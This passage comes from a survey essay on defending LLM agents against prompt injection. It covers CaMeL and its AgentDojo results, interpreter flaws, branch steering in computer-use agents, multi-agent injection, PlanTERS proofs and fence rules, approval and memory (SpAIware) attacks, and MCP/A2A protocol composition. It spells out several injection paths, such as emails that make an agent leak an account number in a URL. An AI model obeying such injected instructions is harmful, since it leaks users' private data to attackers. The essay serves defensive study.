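4. *document* = the file called *name*
5. send *document* to *address*

Several people can edit the notes, so the interpreter tags *notes* as untrusted, and *address* and *name* inherit the tag. Suppose the policy for sending allows a call only if the recipient may already read the contents. If the user has shared the notes and the document with Bob, the interpreter sends the document without asking the user. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address, the new recipient is not a permitted reader, so the interpreter stops at step 5 and can ask the user what to do. It would also stop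 if the address was genuine but the user had never shared the document with Bob, which is inconvenient but a reasonable time to ask.

An attacker could instead leave the address alone and replace the document's name with that of another file that Bob may read. The policy would allow the call and Bob would receive the wrong document, because the policy checks only who receives the data, not whether it is the data the user wanted.

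### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, workplace messaging, travel booking and office work. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and pairs them with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. Each security test places the attacker's instructions in data the agent will read, such as emails, files and web pages. Testers record whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's.

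In the revised version of the CaMeL paper, the system completes 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) repeats the 67% figure from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

Two attacks counted as successful. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that in one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. Debenedetti and colleagues place such cases outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check mistook the quoted text for a successful attack.

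Other teams have found CaMeL much less useful with its policies switched on. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each on two models. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs on one model and 34 on the other with policies off, but only 18 on each with policies on. Both teams were promoting competing systems, and adapting CaMeL to a new setup may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. But the banking comparison changed only whether policies were on, so it is good evidence that the policies cause much of the loss.

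Better engineering would not recover all of it. According to Garby and colleagues, *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) observed that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". One example is a request to do whatever a file instructs, which the agent cannot carry out without letting the file's author choose its actions.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are also unfair to defences like CaMeL. A defended agent fails a task if any step needs a person's approval, while an undefended agent gets full credit for acting without approval, even though many companies would make a person approve its actions too.

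The security scores are weaker evidence than they look. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 banking pairs by what an attack would need. In 97 of them, the program for the user's task would never contain the tool calls the attacker wants, so the attack should fail even without policies. Only the other 47 test the policies. *APPA* (2026) also leaves AgentDojo out because frontier models now resist its standard attacks with no defence. We therefore learn little about what CaMeL adds to a current model from a score of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo, and the case for CaMeL depends mainly on the argument for its design.

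### What "provable" covers

CaMeL's guarantee has two parts. The first is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that the agent makes only the tool calls a plan allows, and that only the user's request and other trusted information determine the plan. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it cannot add new ones. Second, the interpreter checks the policy before every tool call. Neither part requires a model to resist hostile instructions.

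The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, the tools work as described, the tags on incoming data are correct, the policies forbid what they should, and the interpreter has no bugs.

Control-flow integrity can also give very little protection. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In some of Garby and colleagues' runs, the privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions without changing the program. Two attacks succeeded this way with policies turned off.

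Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking is sound, although the word "provable" also suggests that a proof exists. They add that Debenedetti and colleagues themselves call formalisation a "crucial direction" for future work. CaMeL's claim therefore rests on an informal argument, but one about ordinary software, which other people can read and check.

When Garby and colleagues read the interpreter, they found mistakes. If an untrusted value was inserted into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. If a secret caused the program to skip a step, the interpreter did not tag the variables that the step would have changed, although their unchanged values could reveal something about the secret. Fenton had described this kind of leak in 1974. When a program fails, CaMeL lets the privileged model try again, but the retry loop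 runs outside the interpreter, so tags do not carry over between attempts. In their view, a guarantee of this kind covers only what the tracking covers, much as the WPA2 proof held only up to the point where a device installs its key, and they do not blame the mistakes on careless programming.

### Problems that Debenedetti and colleagues left open

Debenedetti and colleagues ask in their own paper whether prompt injection is now solved, and answer "No".

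Side channels remain an open problem for CaMeL. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that an observer may learn something about a secret from how many times a loop repeats, whether an error occurs or how long a step takes. CaMeL's policies examine the values in each tool call, so they can miss all three. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting loops that depend on secrets and making successful and failed steps look alike from outside.

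Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. A large organisation may have hundreds of tools, and the interpreter will enforce even a bad policy. Willison was "deeply nervous" about asking ordinary users to think about security policies, because he still struggled with Amazon's permission system after two decades of work on application security.

Users may also tire of approving actions and agree to everything. Kolluri and colleagues designed an agent called PRUDENTIA to make fewer requests by taking the policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier Microsoft system. But Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals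 in runs without attacks and assumed that users would give them. Once a user vouches for an email, the agent treats all of it as trusted, and they did not test whether users would notice a hostile line before approving it.

CaMeL also does not check the text it shows the user. A summary may repeat a hostile instruction from a document, and the user may follow it. In 2023, Willison raised the same worry about his own dual-LLM pattern.

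### FIDES and later systems

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*) also labels data and checks policies, but its planner chooses one action at a time. The planner can look inside a variable if it needs to, which helps with tasks whose next step depends on what an email says. Its whole context then counts as untrusted, and the policies block most consequential actions. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in AgentDojo, although Garby and colleagues note that Costa's team had set aside two attacks as beyond what the policies covered. The formal guarantee applies to secrets that the agent passes on directly, not to what an observer could infer from its choice of actions. It assumes that the user, the tool descriptions and the labels are all trustworthy.

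Garby and colleagues went further with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove that secret data cannot influence public output in any LLMbda program, including code that a model generates during a run. The proof covers the interpreter that runs the agent, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the formal model. It allows one small leak, since an observer may learn something from whether a program finishes. It also assumes that developers label their data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools. A program may declare untrusted data trusted, as some tasks require, but the proof then no longer rules out harmful actions caused by that data. In tests on the banking tasks, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both when the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file instructed.

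CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL's threat model and uses a model checker to examine each program before it runs. It can enforce rules about a whole sequence of actions, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a program breaks a rule, the model checker produces a counterexample, which the privileged model uses to write a better program. The check is conservative about loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

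### Screens and teams

AgentDojo's tools have clear purposes, such as sending money or reading a calendar. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so it has to plan for everything that might appear there. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, versus about 4 on AgentDojo. The best agents kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

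The guarantee is also weaker in this setting. A deceptive web page can mislead the model that reads the screen, so that the program takes a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The agent never leaves its plan, and a policy is hard to write because the same click may close a banner on one page and open a malicious site on another. The researchers tested extra checks, such as comparing a screenshot with the page's underlying code, but expect any such defence to be probabilistic.

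Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include a co-author of the original CaMeL paper, found a more basic problem when they connected several CaMeL agents. A coordinator asked one agent for information about job applicants from a database, summarised it and asked a second agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a hostile instruction, which the first agent and the coordinator correctly treated as untrusted data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the second agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user and planned an extra email to an outsider.

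Each of the three agents met its own guarantee, which assumes that its user is trustworthy. But the last agent's "user" was another agent that had just handled untrusted text. Alhindi found the same weakness in Meta's rule. Willison had warned in 2023 against feeding one model's output into another, but a builder relying on CaMeL's guarantee could easily have thought the warning no longer applied.

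To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave agents separate channels for instructions and untrusted data, so the data never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new protocol. From the 0.2% alone, a tester might have concluded that the separate guarantees were enough. Teams completed fewer tasks with the protocol, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

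## Machine-checked verdicts on model agents

CaMeL's guarantee has no formal proof, and the theorem that Garby and colleagues proved in Lean applies only to agents written in their own language, LLMbda. In November 2026 Dongol published PlanTERS (short for "plan-then-execute relative security"), which applies one definition of security to many different defences. It contains small models of 25 agents and proves, for each one, whether a hostile email or web page can make it leak more than its task already reveals. Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, checked all the proofs. Some of the verdicts concern rules that builders already use.

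The agents share one architecture. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan of reads, tool calls and calculations. The model does the steps that need language, such as summarising an email. A runtime monitor, ordinary software outside the model, allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted content. Dongol assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it. In the basic version, an obeyed instruction adds one tool call that is not in the plan, and that call can include anything in the agent's memory.

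### Why noninterference is too strict

The classical standard for confidentiality is noninterference, which requires that an outside observer see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the user's secrets. Garby and colleagues proved a property of this kind for LLMbda.

Many useful agents fail this test when they work as intended. Suppose Alice wants her calendar assistant to tell anyone who asks for a meeting when she is free. Its replies depend on her calendar, so it violates noninterference. The usual remedy is declassification, which means writing a policy that lists what the system may release. But each task then needs its own policy, and the policy does not separate the extra information an attack reveals from what the task discloses anyway.

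Not every obeyed injection should count as a breach, either. A stranger might email an instruction to send Alice's calendar, and the assistant might obey it. But the stranger could have learned the same information by asking for a meeting.

### Relative security

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. The idea comes from research on processors that predict which instructions they will need and run them early. The Spectre attacks exploited this prediction, and researchers defined a program as relatively secure if running instructions early adds no leaks to those the program has when its instructions run in order.

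A leak is a pair of runs. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be completed runs with secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂. Write Act(*t*) for the untrusted content that the attacker supplies in a run, and Obs(*t*) for what the attacker sees. The two runs leak (*s*₁, *s*₂) if

Act(*t*₁) = Act(*t*₂) and Obs(*t*₁) ≠ Obs(*t*₂)

The attacker did the same thing both times and saw different results, so the results reveal something about the secrets. Let *O* be the real agent with its monitor, and *V* the reference agent with the same monitor. Then *O* is relatively secure if

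for all runs *t*₁, *t*₂ of *O* that leak (*s*₁, *s*₂), there are runs *v*₁, *v*₂ of *V* that leak (*s*₁, *s*₂)

where *v*₁ starts with the same memory and trusted inputs as *t*₁, and *v*₂ with the same as *t*₂.

The calendar assistant passes because the attacker's emails may differ between *O* and *V*, and a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent send the calendar too. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it include the code in a reply, it fails, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

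Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose a plan lets a stranger guess a four-digit code and answers only yes or no, but an injection makes the agent send the whole code. This is obviously worse, yet the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes, some guess gets different answers from the reference agent. For 1234 and 5678, the guess 1234 does. A stricter version, uniform relative security, fixes this by requiring one fixed rule that determines the reference agent's input from the attacker's input alone, so the guess can't depend on the codes. If the rule gives the guess 1234, the reference agent answers no whether the code is 5678 or 9999, while the real agent's output differs. The fence theorem below also holds under the stricter definition.

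An advantage of relative security is that nobody has to work out why a model did something. It requires only the plan, the monitor and what the attacker can see. Siu and colleagues, by contrast, define agent security through ideal functions, one of which identifies the input that contained the instruction the agent followed. They accept that perfect versions may not exist.

### The account-number summariser

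In the simplest example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email, and the plan has three steps:

1. Read Alice's account number from a trusted source.
2. Read the email.
3. Write a summary and show it to Alice.

The agent can also fetch web pages, although no step in this plan does so. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site with the account number in the URL. The model follows the instruction, the monitor allows the request, and the attacker reads the number.

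To prove that this agent is insecure, Dongol compares two runs with the same email but different account numbers. The attacker sees a different request in each run, whereas the reference agent never fetches anything and so has no matching leak. A proof like this is also a ready-made test case, because it includes two secrets, a hostile email, and the difference to look for.

The repair is a fence, a rule in the monitor that revokes certain tools when the agent reads untrusted content. In this example, reading the email revokes the page-fetching tool. The model may still issue a call to fetch the attacker's page, but the monitor denies it, so the attacker sees nothing. Alice still gets her summary, because the plan does not need the tool.

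Processors also have fences, and placing one just before the instruction that would leak is enough. That would be too late for an agent, because the injection adds its own leaking call, which the model can make at any time after reading the email.

The summariser has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It leaks when it has both the inbox tool and the page-fetching tool, but is secure with only one of them. Willison's advice to remove one part therefore works in this small model.

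Under this definition, removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. Suppose an agent's plan includes sending a secret to an outsider, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same secret through a web request. The agent counts as secure because the reference agent also reveals the secret. If the monitor revokes the sending tool, the reference agent reveals nothing, so the web request counts as a new leak even though the outsider learns no more than before.

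### The fence theorem

Dongol proved that a fence works for every plan, not just the summariser's. The monitor must revoke every tool that an injected instruction can call, no later than the first untrusted read, and must never grant those tools back. The agent is then relatively secure under these conditions:

- Each obeyed instruction makes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses.
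- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing.
- The run ends. If the agent works in an endless loop, the theorem still holds as long as the model does not go on obeying injected instructions forever.

The first half of the proof shows that the real agent departs from the reference agent only by adding requests after it has read something untrusted. The second half shows that the monitor silently denies all such requests. The injected steps therefore change nothing that the attacker can see. The second half does not involve the plan, so it does not have to be redone for each new task.

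Security can depend on the single-call condition. In another example, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its sender. If an injection can overwrite the agent's stored copy of the email with the secret, the plan will send the secret to that sender. A fence around the page-fetching tool does not help, because the plan leaks the secret through a different tool that it needs. The agent is secure again if the injected program runs in a sandbox that discards whatever it writes.

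Fences can also block actions the user wants, which relative security does not measure. If Alice wants the agent to reply to the email, revoking its tool for sending mail prevents that. The reference agent also fails to reply, so the comparison shows no difference. A monitor that denied every call would pass, so a builder has to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

Dongol applied the theorem to a model of the GitHub attack, in which a hostile bug report made an agent publish private data in a proposed code change. If the agent loses its tool for proposing changes when it reads the report, the attack fails. Revoking the tool would also block an honest proposal, which might be what the owner wanted.

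### Twenty-five small agents

The Isabelle development is about 31,600 lines long. Dongol used Claude Code to help produce the theorems and proofs, then checked each definition and theorem in the paper against its Isabelle counterpart. Using AI does not weaken the proofs, because Isabelle rejects any proof with an invalid step. A definition could still fail to match real agents, and a similar mismatch is why the WPA2 proof missed the KRACK attack.

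Ten of the 25 agents are secure and nine leak. For the other six, the verdict depends on a further detail, such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the particular attacks in the example. For instance, one monitor lets an agent fetch only a newsletter's address. The agent is secure against two injections, one that tries to send the secret to the attacker's site and one that fetches the newsletter. But a third injection can make it fetch the newsletter only if the secret is zero, so an attacker who sees whether that request goes out learns whether the secret is zero. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's web tool also leaked data through the agent's choice of permitted requests.

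Another example tests spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. The agent leaks under every marking if the model can ignore the marks, and is secure if the model honours them. Neither result is surprising, but together they show that the argument for spotlighting depends entirely on the assumption that the model honours the marks.

### Testing Meta's switch

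Meta says an agent can safely start with untrusted input and external communication, then make a "one-way switch" to internal systems by disabling communication. Dongol does not discuss this advice, but three of the models include a switch of this kind. In each, the plan locks the agent's sending tool for the rest of the run, but the three differ in where this happens.

| Fence | Order of steps | Verdict |
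|---|---|---|
| Late | Read email, read secret, lock | Leaks the secret |
| Middle | Read email, lock, read secret | Leaks what was already in memory |
| Early | Lock before reading the email | Secure |

Meta's example has the middle order. The agent can no longer send anything by the time it reads the internal data, so this data is safe. But between reading the email and locking the tool, the model can send whatever the agent already had in memory, such as data from an earlier session. The switch therefore prevents theft only if the agent starts with nothing sensitive in memory.

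Meta could reply that its starting configuration already excludes access to private data. That answer works only if the builder also counts stored memories and the user's prompt as private data.

The monitor's restriction on tools has to be one-way. In one looping example, an agent reads a daily report, posts it to Alice's private workspace and then reads an email. The monitor restores the sending tool with each new report, but the model's context still contains the previous day's hostile email. The model follows the email's instructions and sends the new report to the attacker. The loop is secure if the monitor restores the tool only when the model starts a fresh session with an empty context. Meta's rule also treats a fresh context window as a new session.

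An agent with long-term memory needs a stricter definition of "fresh". Dongol modelled SpAIware, an attack that Johann Rehberger reported in 2024. A document made ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory, and every later conversation loaded that instruction. The model agent leaks if the monitor treats loading the memory as part of a clean start, but the endless-loop version of the fence theorem applies again if the monitor treats it as an untrusted read.

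### Approving a tool or a message

Suppose Alice must approve every message her assistant sends. If the monitor records only that she has approved one use of the sending tool, an attack goes like this:

1. The assistant reads a hostile email.
2. Alice approves a harmless reply.
3. Before the plan sends that reply, the model obeys the email and sends private data to the attacker. The monitor allows it, because Alice has approved a message.
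4. The plan tries to send Alice's reply. The monitor denies it, because the approval has been used up.

If the monitor records the exact message instead, it denies the call in step 3 and Alice's reply goes out. Dongol proved that this version is secure against every injected instruction to send a message, provided the model eventually stops following them and the attacker cannot see timing.

An attacker who can see timing still learns something in the unlikely case that the private data is identical to the approved reply. The monitor then allows the injected call and the message leaves slightly early, so the attacker can tell that the data and the reply are the same.

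A limit on the number of messages has the same flaw as approving a tool. If the limit is one, the model can use the one allowed message to send a secret before the plan sends its reply. The limit works if the plan sends its message before the agent reads anything untrusted.

Meta allows both kinds of approval. For its email assistant, a person validates the contents of the draft. For its travel assistant, the developer asks for "human confirmation of any action", which a program could implement by asking a person to approve either the action or the tool. A builder could reasonably think either choice follows the rule, but in this model only approval of the exact message prevents the leak.

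The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot influence the reply Alice approves. In a real assistant, the model often drafts the reply after reading the email, so an injection in the email can alter the draft. The monitor will then send exactly what Alice approved, which does little to protect her if she did not read it. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission requests, so Alice's approval is probably the weaker part of the defence.

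### Two models, with and without tags

Dongol also tested Willison's dual-LLM pattern. The plan reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model write a reply from both, and sends it. An injection in the email cannot add a tool call, because the quarantined model has no tools, but it can make that model copy the notes into the reply, which the plan then sends. Debenedetti and colleagues found the same weakness informally by considering what would happen if the quarantined model returned the wrong address for Bob.

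With tags like CaMeL's, the interpreter marks the notes and any answer based on them as private. The monitor refuses to send private data to the attacker. This agent is secure no matter what the quarantined model does, but it never sends a reply, because even an honest answer counts as private. CaMeL's actual policies are more flexible because they can depend on who may read the data. If the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, for example in an error log, the notes still leak.

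Tags can also miss information revealed by the plan's choices. In another example, the plan asks the quarantined model a question and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so they pass the tag check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the private notes, so the attacker learns one fact about them. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks the conditions behind each value and should prevent this leak, but Dongol modelled only the normal mode.

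Dongol draws six rules for designing monitors from these verdicts:

- Put the fence at the first untrusted read.
- Control reads as well as calls.
- Approve exact calls, not tools.
- Use up budgets before untrusted content arrives.
- Restore tools only in a fresh session.
- Do not let refusals reveal what the agent tried to send.

They are as short as Abadi and Needham's principles for protocols, but each one comes with a theorem or worked example where a reader can look up the conditions under which it holds. Someone who copies only the list won't have those conditions.

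### What the proofs assume

The theorems apply to a real agent only if the software around the model meets seven conditions:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or change a step.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time.
- Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
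- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
- A new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content.
- The attacker cannot write to any source that the plan trusts.

Many products would fail at least one of these conditions. Showing Alice a summary counts as an internal step, so her screen must not load outside images. Data escaped from Superhuman's assistant and from Copilot through such images. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted source. An agent fails the second condition if it has a browser that the monitor does not control.

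Dongol also excludes hijacking from the framework, in which an injection makes the agent do something harmful without leaking data. A "secure" verdict therefore does not rule out the insurance fraud that Blue41 described, or a false tip to the police. It also does not account for side channels, how likely an attack is to succeed, or mistakes by the planner. The framework does not cover teams of agents or tools whose answers depend on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

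The largest excluded group is agents whose model chooses each call as it goes. These agents don't fix a plan before they read untrusted content, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

### How many deployed agents remain

This exclusion rules out most well-known agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. To be included, an agent had to be able to choose its own tools and accept a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, which nearly describes the agents PlanTERS leaves out. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications and five work mainly through a browser or computer. The other 13 are business products, typically workflow builders in which the model acts freely only within individual steps, so parts of them might fit within PlanTERS's scope.

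Agents that companies build for their own use look more promising. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* and found that 16 used predefined workflows. One insurance-approval agent, for instance, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and that agent ran in a sandbox.

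A predefined workflow is still not enough for the theorems to apply, because the model may choose its own calls within a step. Pan and colleagues do not report how many teams had a trusted interpreter or a monitor that checks every read. The teams they interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security, but their separate survey found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data, so such safeguards are needed. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of how common each design is, and their data ends in November 2025.

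Nobody seems to have counted the agents that meet all the conditions, and a percentage estimated from these two studies would be misleading. On my reading, few general-purpose assistants can qualify as they stand, but a company with a fixed workflow could probably rebuild it to meet the conditions.

### Agent protocols that fail together

Agents increasingly use standard protocols to reach tools and delegate tasks to one another. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, March 2026) analysed five of them, of which the best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), for delegation. Like older protocols, these protocols have fixed message formats, but their messages contain ordinary language that a model interprets.

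Zheng and Zhang modeled the protocols in TLA⁺, a language that describes a system by its possible states and the steps between them. They searched the models with the model checker TLC. Their attacker has the Dolev–Yao powers over the network and can also put instructions into a tool's output, exaggerate the abilities an agent advertises, and pass on permissions beyond those it received.

To study combinations, they joined two models through a bridge, a program that carries content from one protocol to the other. The bridge's state records whether an attack has compromised it and whether it has forwarded credentials, and counters track whether its actions appear in an audit log. TLC then checked whether security properties survived. One property is that an agent can delegate only what it was originally allowed to do:

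delegation(*A*, *B*) ⊆ capabilities(*A*)

The five patterns were:

- A tool protocol joined to a delegation protocol. Hostile text in a tool's output passes through the bridge and leads to delegation beyond the original limits.
- A chain of tool servers. Content and credentials pass from one server to the next, so the user's program ends up trusting a server it cannot check.
- A tool protocol joined to a protocol for managing capabilities. An action that needs the user's consent under one protocol can go through the other, which does not ask.
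- A delegation protocol joined to a capability protocol. The two have conflicting rules about who has authority and how long credentials last.
- Delegation across organisations. Limits on delegation break at the boundary because neither side verifies the other.

TLC found violations of 20 of the 21 properties. The chain of servers, which Zheng and Zhang call the most widely deployed pattern, violated all five of its properties. They say that analyzing a single protocol would reveal none of the 20 violations.

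The consent example is the clearest case of protocols that work separately but fail when combined. The first protocol requires the user's permission for a sensitive action. The second does not, so it can carry out the action without breaking its own rules. Once a bridge joins the two, an attacker can avoid the permission request by routing the action through the second protocol.

The total of 20 out of 21 is less impressive than it sounds. Zheng and Zhang had already found 33 violations when they checked the five protocols separately, and some of the combined failures begin with one of those gaps, such as unsanitized tool output. Many of the properties are also what they think a protocol should guarantee, not what its designers promised. No protocol specifies how a bridge should behave, so the result depends partly on the bridge they modelled, and a more careful one might do better.

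The models are small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. The failures TLC found are still valid, but the single property that held may fail in a larger system. People also had to interpret the written specifications, and Zheng and Zhang call their findings preliminary and are withholding details until the affected developers have had time to respond. The study is good evidence that designers have neglected the bridges, but much weaker evidence about how often real systems fail this way.

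### An older result about combining protocols

*Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) had reached a more general conclusion almost thirty years earlier. It showed how an attacker could design a new protocol that is strong by itself but breaks an existing one that uses the same keys. As Canetti and colleagues put it, every protocol interacts insecurely with some other protocol, provided the two share some secret information.

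This is partly a trick, since a second protocol that published all the secrets would be enough. But Kelsey and colleagues also found many realistic cases, and Canetti and colleagues describe one, due to Victor Shoup, in which neither part looks suspicious. A security guard carries a device that proves someone is present. A server sends the device a random challenge, and the device returns it encrypted under a shared key *K*. To agree on *K*, the device (Alice) and the server (Bob) use the Station-to-Station protocol. They exchange public values *Ra* and *Rb*, and each sends a signature on both values, encrypted under *K*.

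1. Charlie intercepts *Ra* from Alice and sends it to Bob as his own.
2. Bob replies with *Rb* and his encrypted signature, and Charlie passes both on to Alice.
3. Alice completes her side and correctly believes that she shares *K* with Bob. Bob is waiting for Charlie's signature encrypted under *K*, which Charlie cannot produce because he does not know *K*.
4. Charlie, posing as Bob, sends Alice his own signature as if it were a challenge. Her device encrypts it under *K* and returns it.
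5. Charlie forwards the result to Bob, who accepts it.

From then on, Bob credits Charlie with every challenge that Alice answers. As with the Triple Handshake, someone who checked each exchange separately could easily miss the attack.

Canetti and colleagues recommend never using a protocol's keys unaltered elsewhere. If Station-to-Station and the challenge system derive separate keys from *K*, Alice's answer in step 4 is useless to Bob. They also recommend labelling every message with its protocol. Honest software can reject a message with the wrong label, but a language model may follow an instruction whatever its label. A bridge between agents therefore needs something closer to separate keys, such as the separate channels for instructions and data that Peters-Gill and colleagues built for teams of CaMeL agents.

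## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Four of the eight arguments below are about security protocols and four are about AI agents. A rule of thumb counts as flawed if it fails when treated as an assurance, even if it was meant only as a warning.

| Case | Kind of argument | Who accepted it | Time until someone published a flaw | Premise that failed | What would have exposed it |
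|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol (1978) | Informal argument, then a proof in BAN logic (1989) | Its designers and the inventors of BAN logic | 17 years, 6 after the proof | Everyone Alice contacts is honest | A model with a dishonest registered user |
| Rules for designing protocols (1994) | Rules of thumb | Protocol designers, as advice | 2 years | A more explicit message is always safer | Asking what each rule is for |
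| WPA2 handshake (2003) | Hand proof in the symbolic model (2005) | Researchers and makers of Wi-Fi devices | 14 years, 12 after the proof | A device never repeats a packet number under one key | A model that includes key installation |
| TLS 1.3 (2018) | Machine-checked proofs | The IETF and several research teams | 1 year | Only Bob could have sent a valid message | A model in which one machine is both client and server |
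| Lethal trifecta (2025), as an assurance | Rule of thumb | Some agent builders | 3 months | The agent has no other way to send data out | A list of every route out, including the user's screen |
| Agents Rule of Two (2025) | Rule of thumb with a diagram | Meta | A few days | An agent without sensitive access can do no harm | One counterexample |
| Dual-LLM pattern (2023) | Informal argument | Willison, with reservations | 2 years | If the plan is safe, so are the values it uses | A request in which a tool acts on the quarantined model's output |
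| PlanTERS (2026) | Machine-checked proofs | Dongol | None known after a month | None known | Checking a real agent against its seven conditions |

In the proofs about Needham–Schroeder, WPA2 and TLS 1.3, the conclusions all follow from the assumptions. The failures came from the assumptions themselves or from the choice of what to prove, so a program that checks proofs line by line would not have prevented any of them.

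### Five kinds of failure

The Needham–Schroeder protocol and the pre-shared keys of TLS 1.3 both failed because of an unstated assumption about the participants. *Attacking Authentication Protocols* (Clark, 1996) lists the informal rules that protocol designers used, taken from Burrows, Abadi and Needham. By one of these rules, if Alice believes only she and Bob know a key, she should conclude that anything encrypted under it "comes originally from B — or from you!" The last three words describe the Selfie attack, which leaves Alice connected to herself. Drucker and Gueron found it 23 years later in TLS 1.3. In Clark's example, Alice sends an encrypted number as a challenge, the attacker sends it back as his own challenge, and her answer to him also answers her original one.

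A proof can also establish the wrong property, as the 2005 WPA2 proof did by covering only the goals listed in the Wi-Fi standard. This is hard to spot because properties have reassuring names, such as "secrecy", and few readers look up the formulas that define them.

In other cases the model leaves out a mechanism that matters, as the WPA2 proof left out key installation. Clark describes an older example, due to Colin Boyd, in Needham and Schroeder's shared-key protocol. Near the end, Bob sends Alice {*Nb*}*Kab*, and she proves that she has the key by returning {*Nb* − 1}*Kab*. In the symbolic model, nobody without *Kab* can produce that reply. But if the parties use a stream cipher, which encrypts one bit at a time, and both messages get the same keystream, an attacker can sometimes produce it without the key. When *Nb* is odd, which is half the time, *Nb* − 1 differs from it only in the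 last bit, so the attacker can flip the last bit of Bob's encrypted message and send it back as the correct reply.

Parts that are safe separately can fail in combination. This happened with the features behind the Triple Handshake attack, and later with the team of CaMeL agents. A reviewer who checks such parts one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

Finally, people attach labels that are stronger than the arguments behind them. Meta's diagram marked some agents "Safe", and CaMeL's designers call it provably secure although its data tracking has no formal proof. This failure is the easiest to correct, because only the wording has to change, but it is also the most likely to mislead a builder who reads only a summary.

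### Counting the protocols that nobody broke

These eight cases cannot be used to estimate how often such arguments fail, because researchers and teachers write and teach more about broken protocols than about ones that work. Estimating a failure rate requires examining a whole group of designs, including those that worked and drew little attention.

*A Survey of Authentication Protocol Literature* (Clark and Jacob, 1997) lists published protocols under 42 headings, some of which cover several variants. *An On-the-Fly Model-Checker for Security Protocol Analysis* (Basin, Mödersheim and Viganò, 2003) counts 33 flawed protocols in that survey and reports that its tool, OFMC, found attacks on 32 of them. Counted by heading, the known attacks affect 26 of the 42, or about 62%.

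That figure is probably too high for published protocols in general. Clark and Jacob were also surveying how protocols fail, so they had reason to include instructive failures. Their library contains failed repairs too. The online archive of LSV, a French verification laboratory, records that Hwang and Chen corrected two flaws in the SPLICE/AS protocol, and that Clark and Jacob then had to correct the repaired version. According to *Cryptographic competitions*, researchers broke each of seven related identification protocols, from HB to HBsharp, within a year of its proposal.

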